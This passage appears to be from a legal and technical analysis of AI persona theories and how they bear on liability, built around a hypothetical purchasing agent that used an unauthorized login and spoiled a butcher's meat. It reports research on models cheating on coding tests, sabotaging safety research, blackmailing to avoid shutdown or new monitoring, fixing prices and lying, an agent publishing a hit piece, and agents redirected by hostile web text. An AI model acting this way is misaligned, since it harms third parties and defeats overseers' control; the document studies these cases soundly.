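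Courts are often reluctant to hold a company's owner personally liable for harm the company causes. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. The owner had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance per cab that the law required. The state's highest court held that having too little insurance did not by itself make him personally liable, and that the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low.

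A legislature could require A-corps to carry a realistic minimum of insurance. If the minimum were $100,000, the policy would cover the butcher's whole loss. But the butcher would also recover in full if the law required the restaurant to carry the same no-fault insurance for its agent, and the legislature wouldn't have to create a new kind of company.

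## What does it mean to say that a model is playing a character?

A legislature would have to decide what an AI agent is before it could give the agent duties or a fund of its own. One influential answer is that a language model produces the behavior of characters, including the helpful assistant people talk to. On this persona-simulation view, asking what the restaurant's purchasing agent "wanted" when it used the wholesaler's login is like asking what Hamlet wanted, since both are questions about a character.

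### How a text predictor comes to play a part

A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting base model gives a probability for every possible next token. To write a passage, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

To predict text well, a model needs some representation of the people who wrote it or appear in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A base model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference, which would be hard without tracking what both characters knew and wanted. Researchers call such a character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*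 (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona if their values stay the same.

A base model may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, so the developer gives it a script in which a user speaks and an assistant replies. The model fills in the assistant's lines. Further training, called post-training, makes those lines more helpful and accurate and less harmful. On the persona-simulation view, the assistant is still a character after this training, though it has become the one the model usually plays.

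Much of this view's vocabulary comes from the essay *Simulators* (janus, 2022), which distinguishes a simulator from the things it simulates. The laws of physics govern people but do not have their aims. Similarly, a network that continues a story about a villain does not have the villain's aims, and may well write the villain's downfall. Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to the model's own limits, so a very capable model can play an incompetent buyer.

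### One role or a spread of possible roles

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot in two ways. In the simpler description, the chatbot plays a single role, like an actor who has studied a part. In the more accurate one, which the paper compares to improvised theater, it keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

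Their main illustration is the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a chatbot without hidden notes only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without ever choosing an object. If the player gives up and asks what the object is, the chatbot might name a teapot. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot might name a lamp, which fits the earlier answers equally well.

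The purchasing agent may likewise have no settled character when it comes to using other people's passwords. If the restaurant ran the same task ten times, the agent might ask for permission in eight runs and use the login without asking in two, and no single run would show what the agent is "really" like.

Regenerating an answer can also help explain a false statement. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot that is making something up will give answers that vary widely, while one playing an honest speaker with wrong information will keep giving the same answer. A chatbot playing a deceiver may also be consistent, but it will adjust its story to what each listener knows. The restaurant could try this with the email about the butcher. If the agent called the butcher insolvent in one run, closed for repairs in the next and under new ownership in a third, it was probably inventing an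 explanation for the missing goods.

Shanahan and colleagues warned that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account could do real damage even if it was only playing a part. They were writing about base models, and doubted that the distinction between simulator and character would stay clear after further training, which today's AI agents have had a great deal of.

### The persona selection model

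Marks and colleagues apply the older idea to models that have been through post-training. In their account, a base model has learned a range of possible assistants, some helpful, some rude and some manipulative. Each training example then works as evidence about which one is speaking. If the training rewards a particular answer, assistants who would give that answer become more likely and the others less likely. In the notation of probability theory:

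P(persona | answer) ∝ P(answer | persona) × P(persona)

Suppose a model starts with a 99% weight on a conscientious buyer, who would use a stranger's password 1% of the time, and a 1% weight on a corner-cutter, who would use it half the time. After one training example that rewards using the password, the corner-cutter's weight rises to about 34%, and after a second such example, to 96%. Real training does not follow the formula exactly, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not support a strict version of it. But the example shows how rewarding a few shortcuts could change the whole character.

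Training still leaves a range of assistants that the model could play, so the text of a conversation can shift that range further. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the assistant is perfectly consistent, that a model always stays in character or that the character explains everything a model does. They also accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as how to format a tool call.

Some of the evidence comes from training that had surprisingly broad effects. A model trained to use outdated names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Researchers trained another model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although they had not trained it on examples of doing so.

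Other evidence comes from odd behavior that training had no obvious reason to produce. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about its secret goal, the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI.

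Researchers have also found that the same internal patterns are active when a model reads about sarcastic or secretive people and when its assistant character behaves that way. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be skewed, because researchers can probably recognize patterns carried over from ordinary text more easily than patterns created by post-training.

Some model behavior does not look like the behavior of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an actor given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but a theory that can explain any strange result as an acting error is hard to disprove.

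### When a model learns to cheat

The best-known evidence for the persona selection model comes from a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not appear when the code was secure or when the training data presented the flaws as educational.

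Later in 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect with cheating. They taught a Claude model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and, in 12% of attempts at one task, to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misconduct. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

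In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. They then tested how it behaved in other settings, including whether it would blackmail someone to block a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse, but those that had learned it under instructions approving of cheating scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

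Other attempts have had mixed results. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that approving of the cheating had no measurable benefit in the models they tested. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated nearly 100% of the time while their training instructions included a particular sentence, and almost never once the researchers removed it. This success differs from Anthropic's, where the model kept cheating but did not become worse in other ways.

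Another of Jose and Stastny's results fits the persona selection model less well. Before teaching models to cheat, they trained them on about 56,000 invented documents that described such cheating as helpful to developers. The models came to defend that opinion even under hostile questioning. After learning to cheat, they behaved worse than models that hadn't read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, against 0.25 to 0.36. If documents about an assistant shape its character, as they did for Pangolin, these documents should have limited the harm from learning to cheat.

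Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one. When they used other documents to link cheating with judging actions by their consequences, later training in cheating did make the model reason that way. They tested only one model on one set of tasks, but a developer should still be cautious about relying on what a model says it believes, because this model's opinion of cheating poorly predicted how training in cheating would change it.

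### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character inside three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, including consultant, reviewer, ghost and leviathan. For each role, they asked the model 240 questions under five different instructions. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and averaged them for each role. They also recorded the activations for the model's ordinary answers.

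The main difference among the roles was how much they resembled the assistant. Reviewers and consultants resembled it most and bards and ghosts least, and the order was nearly the same in all three models. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average for the roles.

The researchers then pushed the models along this axis while the models were running. Qwen normally still introduced itself as a language model when told to act as a debugger, but when pushed away from the assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing models toward the assistant made them harder to misuse. Without any push, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time when told to adopt a harmful persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the same questions directly. In Qwen and Llama, limiting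 how far the activations could move from the assistant cut the harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall scores on tests of ability.

Models also drifted away from the assistant character when nobody was trying to make them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, but moved away when discussing a user's emotional problems or the nature of AI. In one case that Anthropic describes, Qwen replied cautiously at first but later encouraged a user's delusion about awakening its consciousness. Distance from the assistant made harmful answers more likely, but the role the model played also mattered. Models gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

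Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its usual character. They also found signs of the axis in base models, where it made helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants more likely. This supports the claim that developers build the assistant out of human characters already in the training text.

These results suggest that drift is not the most likely explanation for the purchasing agent's behavior. Buying crates is a practical task with a clear end, and requests of that kind kept models close to the assistant character. If that holds for the agent, it was probably still playing the assistant when it used the login. But Lu and colleagues studied conversations, not agents that use tools for hours or days. Differences between roles also accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activations during ordinary chats.

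### Is there an agent behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open how much agency lies outside the assistant. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about the future and acting to bring about the preferred result. They describe several possibilities:

- **Operating system:** the network runs the simulation and has no aims of its own, so any goals belong to the characters.
- **Router:** training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters. A model trained to hold users' attention might change persona whenever a user seems bored, even if none of its personas cares about attention.
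- **Shoggoth:** the network has alien goals and uses the assistant as a mask. The name comes from a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.
- **Actor:** another humanlike character plays the assistant and may distort the part for its own reasons.
- **Narrative:** the model simulates a whole story, in which a helpful assistant might turn bad because characters in such stories often do.

One experiment counts against the simplest form of the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the assistant would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, not the assistant's reply, so a neutral predictor should have treated the two results as about equally likely. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over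 many versions of the test, the base model was close to even. The experiment does not show whether the network has acquired the assistant's preferences or the assistant's traits have leaked into everything the model writes.

Janus and Shanahan's group come closest to the view that the character is the only agent. *Simulators* looks for a word for something that role-plays "minus the implication that someone is behind the mask". A reply to the forum post *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes this passage to argue that the post was wrong to say that janus's view implies a shoggoth. Recent models offer some support for janus's view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the request as part of a computer file and showed no sign of a goal. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models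 can recognize when they are producing the text themselves, while base models cannot. It concludes that if such a model has a self, that self is the assistant.

The main rival view is that a model trained heavily on results develops goals of its own. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so training on results can produce goal-directed behavior without drawing on an existing character. Marks and colleagues reply that a language model already has characters that pursue goals, and that training tends to reuse them, as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They had not noticed the persona selection model becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they accept that it could.

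A commenter on a forum copy of *the persona selection model* proposes something in between, in which training on results gradually distorts the assistant instead of replacing it. The assistant might still call itself honest but come to accept convenient falsehoods. It might start gathering information and resources to help users and later do so out of habit. The goals would still be the assistant's, but it would no longer resemble anyone in the original training text.

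*The Pando Problem* gives reasons to doubt that a model is a single agent. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 aspen trunks in Utah that share one root system, so a botanist can count it as many trees or one organism. The essay divides a model into reflex-like reactions, a fairly stable character and the underlying prediction mechanism, and notes that these layers can conflict. An observer who expects a humanlike individual may overestimate how stable an AI system's goals are, and may miss cooperation between copies that nobody told to work together.

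### Objections to talk of characters

A more basic objection is that "predicting the next word" explains some behavior better than "playing a character" does. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* tested ChatGPT by asking it for reviews of nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters. An honest character should have admitted to not having seen the film, but ChatGPT wrote confident reviews. This makes sense if the model is imitating text from the internet, where people who haven't seen a film rarely post reviews of it.

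Commenters replied that ChatGPT could be simulating Spock, the scrupulous science officer from *Star Trek*, in a world where the film exists. Someone who asks for Spock's review probably wants him to have seen it. But if defenders of the character view can choose the imaginary world after reading the answer, their view will fit almost any answer.

The persona selection model faces a similar complaint. One commenter argued that it could have explained the opposite result in the insecure-code experiment equally well, because most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. One of the post's authors replied that many of the examples looked worse than careless, and estimated that about a sixth of them gave every user of a computer full access to a file for no reason. The author also argued that the theory only required malicious answers to become more common, not to become the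 norm. This is a good defense of that one result, but the critic is right that a prediction made before an experiment would be more convincing.

Others consider the theory out of date. A commenter called Jan wrote that it was "ca 1-2 years behind" the best current understanding and did not fit models with character training very well. Marks and colleagues had already said they weren't claiming originality, and an old idea can be correct. But the criticism about character training has some merit. Anthropic now trains Claude on a long document describing its intended character, which Marks and colleagues describe as an attempt to create a new kind of character. The word "selection" fits creating a character less well than it fits choosing among characters the model already knows.

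### What each account predicts about the login

Each account suggests a different reason why the purchasing agent used a login nobody had given it, and a different way to change what it does next time.

| Account | Why the agent used the login | What should make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The character is the agent | It was playing a buyer who cuts corners | Training or instructions that suggest a more scrupulous buyer |
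| A spread of possible characters | This run happened to settle on such a buyer | Running the task again, or an early step that rules such buyers out |
| Goals learned from results | The login helped to complete the order | Making the login useless for the task, or penalizing its use in training |
| Next-word prediction | In similar text, a command that uses a password often follows the password | Changing how the shared file presents the password |
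| Several layers in conflict | A reflex-like reaction overrode the character's usual caution | Training that targets the reaction itself |

Researchers could test these predictions by running the task hundreds of times on a copy of the wholesaler's system. If the agent is playing a corner-cutter, it should cut corners elsewhere too, perhaps by hiding a mistake in the bill. If it has learned to pursue results, it should use the login more often when the order would otherwise fail, whatever kind of buyer its instructions describe. If it is mainly continuing familiar text, moving the password to an unusual kind of document could change its behavior more than changing the buyer's description or whether the order would otherwise fail.

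More than one account could be true of the same agent, and the log from a single incident would rarely show which ones are. An entry such as "The cold room is full, but I have a login that can make space" would fit every row of the table. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face reportedly called their own conduct unethical in their reasoning, which is just as ambiguous. They may have been playing a character who knew the conduct was wrong and went ahead anyway, or their training as assistants may have produced the words while training on results produced the actions.

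## Does the character view change who should bear liability?

An ambiguous log matters less if a court can award damages without deciding what produced the words in it. The butcher's lawyer would say the court can, because the meat spoiled regardless of whether the purchasing agent was playing a part, pursuing a goal or continuing a familiar pattern of text. The restaurant's lawyer might answer that a deliberate wrong requires someone who acted deliberately, and that the character view rules out the agent, the only candidate.

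### Why the view might shift the loss

Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute goals to a language model, but sensible to attribute them to a character in the text it produces. If they are right, only a fictional character, a ruthless buyer, meant to enter the cold room, and a fictional character can't be prosecuted. The software had no aims and the people at the restaurant knew nothing about the login, so nobody real intended the act.

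A fictional character has an author, who may not be the developer. A company that trains a model to play thousands of characters looks more like a theater than a playwright. If the restaurant's instructions describe a buyer who never takes no for an answer, the restaurant chose that character, and perhaps it should bear the loss.

In the nearest published argument, *Simulated Reasoning and the Crisis of Legal Liability*, Kildeev (2026) argues that theories of legal responsibility presuppose a thinking subject, and that this assumption becomes unstable once legal practice relies on systems that only simulate reasoning. The article applies this to lawyers' duties of disclosure, judges' use of AI and the work of notaries, but not to damaged goods. It is a further inference that whoever chose the character should pay.

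Authorship is a weak basis for that step. *Between Puppet and Actor* (2025) describes a simulated town of 25 AI characters, each with a short written persona, and discusses whether the writer of the personas is also the author of a love drama that later develops. That question is about creative credit, which follows different rules from blame. A parent who leaves a toddler alone with paint in a neighbor's house did not design the resulting picture but may still have to pay for damage to the carpet. Users of character chatbots also disagree about who is responsible. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), some participants blamed the platform for unpleasant exchanges, while others blamed the character's creator or themselves.

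### Why most of the law would stay the same

Negligence, product liability and contract law do not require anyone to have intended harm, so a court can apply them without finding that the AI has a mind. It would look at what each company did, what it controlled and which risks it should have noticed, none of which depends on what the model is.

Several writers have argued that a machine's lack of intent does not excuse humans. The essayist chorrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain*, holds that the machine's lack of agency concentrates responsibility on the people who design, deploy and use it. On this view, their culpability depends on what they knew, when they knew it and what they did about it. This describes fault well, but "concentrates" overstates what the law does. Some human decision lies behind every software accident, and if none of those decisions was careless,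 the victim may recover nothing.

*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on the use of AI to draft laws, points out that even if a model's output has no intention behind it, the person who operates or created the model acts intentionally. But a restaurant can intend to run a purchasing agent without intending to enter a cold room, so the point supports a claim for carelessness much better than a claim for an intentional tort.

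Defamation law offers an older precedent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who reasons that a language model's output can support a defamation claim even if no human composed it. Earlier claims over statements produced by machines relied on human error in designing or operating the machine, although no one had meant to write the statement.

Yao calls the search for intent inside the user or the neural network a dead end. Vague instructions rarely reveal what a user wanted, and methods for reading a network's internal workings are not reliable enough to decide a lawsuit. But choosing a character is a human act that usually leaves a written record, so a court could consider that choice without examining the user's mind or the network.

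### One cold room and four sources for the character

Suppose the agent uses the same login and spoils the same $90,000 of meat in four cases, and only the source of the harmful character differs:

1. The developer's ordinary assistant cuts corners, and nobody has asked it to play anything else.
2. The restaurant's standing instructions describe a legendary buyer who never backs down.
3. The employee types "buy like a pirate captain" before asking for 400 crates.
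4. The agent reads a stranger's web page, and the text there brings out a thief.

The table applies existing rules, and Rhode Island's bill as an example of strict liability, to each case. Its entries are inferences, since no court has decided such a case.

| Rule | Developer's default | Restaurant's instructions | Employee's request | Stranger's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nobody | The restaurant, only if it wanted or expected unauthorized access | The employee, on the same condition | The stranger, if the text was an attack |
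| Agency law | The software is a tool | The software is a tool | The restaurant answers for a careless employee | The software is a tool |
| Electronic-agent statutes | Do not cover the meat | Do not cover the meat | Do not cover the meat | Do not cover the meat |
| Product defect | Vendor, perhaps developer | Vendor, if it should have expected such instructions | Vendor, if it should have expected such requests | Vendor, if outside text could too easily redirect the agent |
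| Negligence | Any careless company | Restaurant's share rises | Employee's fault adds to the restaurant's bill | An attacker's fault counts too |
| Rhode Island's bill | Developer | Developer escapes if the restaurant could have foreseen the conduct | Developer escapes if the employee could have foreseen it | Developer, unless the user could have foreseen it |

In a dispute over the 4,000 crates, the electronic-agent statutes would bind the restaurant to the order regardless of which character placed it, unless the wholesaler had obtained the order by fraud.

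When the agent is the developer's default assistant, this is the familiar case in which the jury assigned 50% of the fault to the vendor, 30% to the restaurant and 20% to the developer.

If the restaurant wrote the agent's character, that would mainly change those shares. If the jury instead assigned 40% to the vendor, 50% to the restaurant and 10% to the developer, the restaurant would bear $45,000 of the loss rather than $27,000. The butcher would still receive $90,000 if everyone could pay. An instruction never to back down does not show that the restaurant wanted anyone's cold room opened. "Use any access you can find" comes much closer to showing that, especially if the manager who wrote it knew that the shared files contained other companies' passwords.

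The vendor would still be exposed to liability, because a company that invites customers to describe their buyer's personality should expect some of them to describe a bold one. Yao makes a similar argument about users who switch an agent to autonomous mode. Making that choice knowingly can increase the user's share of the fault, but letting the agent send replies automatically does not give it permission to invent false accusations.

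The employee's request makes a larger difference because it brings a human employee back into the case. If a sensible employee would have realized that the pirate character might change what the agent did and not just how it wrote, the request was careless. The restaurant would then be liable under the ordinary employer rule, even if its managers had chosen and set up the agent with great care, and the butcher would not need a court to extend that rule to software. The employee may be able to argue that the request was reasonable, though, since people often ask chatbots for a funny voice and only the wording changes. Shanahan and colleagues note that users can lead a model into an unintended role without meaning to.

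A stranger who writes text that an agent reads can become another defendant. If a rival hid commands in a web page to make visiting agents steal, the rival intended the unauthorized access and used the agent as its instrument. The restaurant and the vendor could not necessarily blame the rival for everything, because the danger of hostile web pages is one reason it is careless to give an agent unguarded access. But the rival may be impossible to find, and under several liability, where each defendant owes only its own share of the damages, the butcher could lose the share the jury assigned to the rival. If the page contained only an innocent short story about a burglar, its writer would owe nothing, and the butcher would again have only the three companies to sue.

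Rhode Island's bill is the exception to this pattern of shifting shares. It exempts the developer when the user could have foreseen the conduct, so a reckless description of the buyer could release the developer completely. The butcher would then have to prove the restaurant's negligence instead.

### A personality file in a real case

The closest real incident to a deployer writing an agent's character is an AI agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer, in February 2026. Shambaugh later published the agent's personality file in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026). The file described the agent, called MJ Rathbun, as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not stand down. It also included instructions not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, with everything else "fair game". Shambaugh found no sign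 of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

The anonymous operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Shambaugh, the victim, made these estimates without full activity logs and accepts that the operator could have invented the file.

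Even if the file is genuine, it has no clear author. OpenClaw, the tool that ran the agent, supplies a default personality file with an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator wrote some lines but did not know when "Don't stand down" first appeared. The operator also switched between models from several companies, apparently with the same personality file, which gives some support to the argument for blaming whoever chose the character.

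A court could avoid the question of authorship by looking at the operator's conduct. The operator let the agent publish without review, told it not to ask, and kept it running for six days after the attack. Those facts would be evidence of carelessness even if the file had been blank. The file is some evidence that the harm was foreseeable, but weaker evidence than it may seem, because a reader who did not know about the attack could easily have thought the file harmless.

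### What developers now have reason to foresee

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found that narrow training in bad behavior can change a model's wider character, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Before then, a developer could plausibly say that teaching a model to cheat on programming tests had nothing to do with how it would treat a wholesaler's computer. A company that uses such training now has reason to expect misconduct in unrelated tasks, even if nobody could have predicted the cold room incident. This is a legal inference that courts have not yet considered.

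Harmful answers are frequent enough in tests to justify checking models for them. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the rate of harmful answers after training on insecure code rose from roughly 20% in GPT-4o to 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the GPT-4o rate falls to 6% on a broader set of 48 questions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic found misconduct of this type when it assessed its own Claude 4 models during training.

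The same reasoning could apply to the vendor. Suppose it trains the developer's model further on transcripts of human buyers who bluff and exploit suppliers' mistakes. The vendor may want only a tougher negotiator, but the training could also make the agent more willing to use a stranger's password.

Companies can take the fairly simple precaution of screening training data before using it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice. A company can flag suspicious data by measuring how it lines up with these directions. If the check costs a few thousand dollars and the product will run in thousands of businesses, a vendor that skips it may look careless.

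Passing a general safety test might not be enough. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that three common remedies can hide misconduct from general tests: diluting the bad data, adding harmless training afterwards, and telling the model during training that the behavior is acceptable. The misconduct still appears when a prompt resembles the original training. A vendor that trained its agent on hard bargaining should therefore test it on purchases, in a setting where it has access to passwords.

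A defendant could reply that the science is unsettled. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on insecure code, it gave harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Training on the same code presented as educational material raised the rate to 4.5% to 8.0%, although other research had led people to expect a lower rate for the educational version. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that narrow training both shifts the assistant toward a darker character and damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. These disputes matter less to a judge than to someone trying to explain the effect, because a company can foresee that a product may misbehave without knowing why.

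### Character training as a safer design

Developers choose their assistants' characters deliberately. Anthropic made character training an explicit stage with Claude 3 in 2024, and the company says its researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behavior (quoted in RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and conduct, and states that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. A developer that publishes such a document cannot easily claim that nobody chose the character.

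The butcher could therefore treat the character as part of the product's design and argue that a more scrupulous buyer was a reasonable alternative. A rival product without the harmful trait is good evidence that a company could have left it out. For example, chorrocks describes a Harvard Business School audit of six companion apps, which found that more than a third of users' goodbyes met with guilt appeals or other pressure to stay. One app, Flourish, showed no such manipulation.

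The most relevant experiment on agents is by Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). They wrote a document describing an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, so its attitude to a given gamble does not depend on how much it already has. If such an agent prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, it does so whether it controls $1,000 or $1 million. They then trained four models to act on that description, using text the models themselves produced.

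The four trained models had never seen the benchmark's question format, yet they did about as well as models trained on it, and two did better than those models on unfamiliar kinds of decision. This suggests that a developer can instill the broad disposition a purchasing agent needs without anticipating every situation. But caution about its own resources would not necessarily have saved the meat. An agent that avoids losing the restaurant's money might still take risks with a butcher's goods, so the developer would also have to train concern for other people's property.

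Another design would block the harmful character inside the model. Nadaf found that a small set of internal directions associated with reckless and cautious personas existed in the model before any harmful training. In one experiment, removing those directions throughout training cut broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. The procedure also removed the narrow behavior that the training was meant to teach. A vendor could fairly object that this design is not a reasonable alternative for a negotiating agent, because the agent would not learn to negotiate.

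Other researchers have achieved less drastic results. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that a related method reduced the harm from insecure-code training about tenfold in one 32-billion-parameter model and sixfold in a smaller one. Nadaf's attempts to repair a model by editing it after training failed. If that holds for other models, the choice of design belongs mainly to the company that trains the model, and a restaurant can do little to change the design later.

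The butcher would still have to prove that a model with a different character would probably have saved the meat. Experts could run the task 1,000 times with each version of the model. If the original used the login in 200 runs, the retrained version would ordinarily have to use it in fewer than 100. An approval step outside the model is easier to defend as an alternative because it stops the command regardless of the model's character.

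### What a character's motive proves

A motive stated in an AI agent's log is usually weak evidence of anyone's intent, because a character can state a motive that no human has. For example, Claude Opus 4 produced text naming paperclips as its secret goal, though nobody at Anthropic wanted paperclips. A log line such as "The butcher's meat is not my problem. I always get the deal." would still sound like a confession if it were read to a jury.

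The line could still be useful if it connected a person to the harm. If the restaurant's instructions contained "always get the deal", the log would show that the agent had applied them. That would be evidence about causation, and perhaps about what the person who wrote the instructions should have expected. It would prove intent only if the instructions specified the harmful act or made it practically certain. If a manager read the line before the agent touched the cold room and let it continue, the manager's knowledge would matter far more than the character's motive.

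Even when an AI's motive clearly comes from a human, the AI may choose the means itself. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The people who set the task wanted profit, but that does not show that they wanted it to form a cartel.

Experts can test where a stated motive came from by deleting the restaurant's description of the buyer and repeating the task. If the ruthless remarks disappear, the description probably produced them. If they remain, the developer's or vendor's training is a more likely source. Either result would help a court decide whose choices contributed to the damage, though neither shows what a human wanted.

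The character's motive would matter more under Rhode Island's bill because the bill includes a presumption about an AI system's mental state. AI Frontiers explains that the presumption would help victims because AI models are opaque and intent is hard to prove even when the defendant is human. A developer might try to rebut it by arguing that the ruthless buyer was only a character. If courts accepted that argument, it would work for almost every language model, and the presumption would be nearly useless. It would be more sensible for courts to require evidence that the conduct looked accidental, such as a log in which the agent mistook the cold room for the restaurant's own.

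### From novels and games to real actions

The most developed argument about fiction and responsibility supports holding companies responsible. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots with novels and video games. They start from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that a work of fiction is a prop in a game of make-believe, like a cup that children use as a stethoscope. A chatbot's text is a prop that responds, so the user and the chatbot build the story together. For example, one woman told ChatGPT to act as her possessive boyfriend, and it added two other lovers to the story.

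A novelist controls every word of a book before publication but has almost no control over it afterwards. When people linked *The Sorrows of Young Werther* to suicides among young men, Goethe could not change the copies readers already owned. Game studios keep more control after release because they can watch how people play and issue updates. A chatbot company determines less of the content than a novelist or a game studio does, because each user shapes the conversation, and this might seem to make the company less responsible.

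Voinea and colleagues conclude the opposite, because the company chooses the chatbot's initial personality, can monitor conversations live and can change or withdraw the product. For example, after chatbots from the companion app Replika sexually harassed users, the company reduced their capacity for erotic role-play. Companies also make it less obvious that a conversation is fiction by giving chatbots memories, having them flatter users and making the interface look like a messaging app. Under the test that Voinea and colleagues use, a company is morally responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and taken steps to prevent, even if nobody intended it. Alexander and colleagues note that the complaint in the *Garcia* chatbot case similarly blames the company, even though the company could not control the chatbot's exact words.

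Voinea and colleagues write about conversation and moral blame, so applying their argument to tool calls and damages in the cold-room case is an inference. The make-believe part of the argument does not apply to the butcher. On Walton's account, people take part in a game only if they consider themselves subject to its rules, and the butcher never joined one. Character.AI can remind its users that everything its characters say is made up, but a similar notice would not keep the butcher's meat cold. Shanahan and colleagues made a related point in 2023, when they wrote that the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once role-play has real effects.

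The arguments from control and monitoring are stronger when an AI agent operates equipment than when a chatbot talks to someone. A chatbot's words harm someone only after a person has read them and reacted, often in ways the company cannot observe. An agent's command to a cold room passes through software that can hold, check and refuse it. Causation is also simpler to prove, because no reader's choice comes between the command and the damage.

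But a different company may have control. Voinea and colleagues usually have in mind a single company that trains the chatbot, runs it and sees the conversations. The purchasing agent's log, however, may be on the vendor's servers, where the developer can't read it, for good reasons of confidentiality. A developer that published its model for anyone to download could not monitor it at all. If responsibility depends on the ability to watch and intervene, the vendor and the restaurant should bear more of it than the comparison with chatbot companies suggests.

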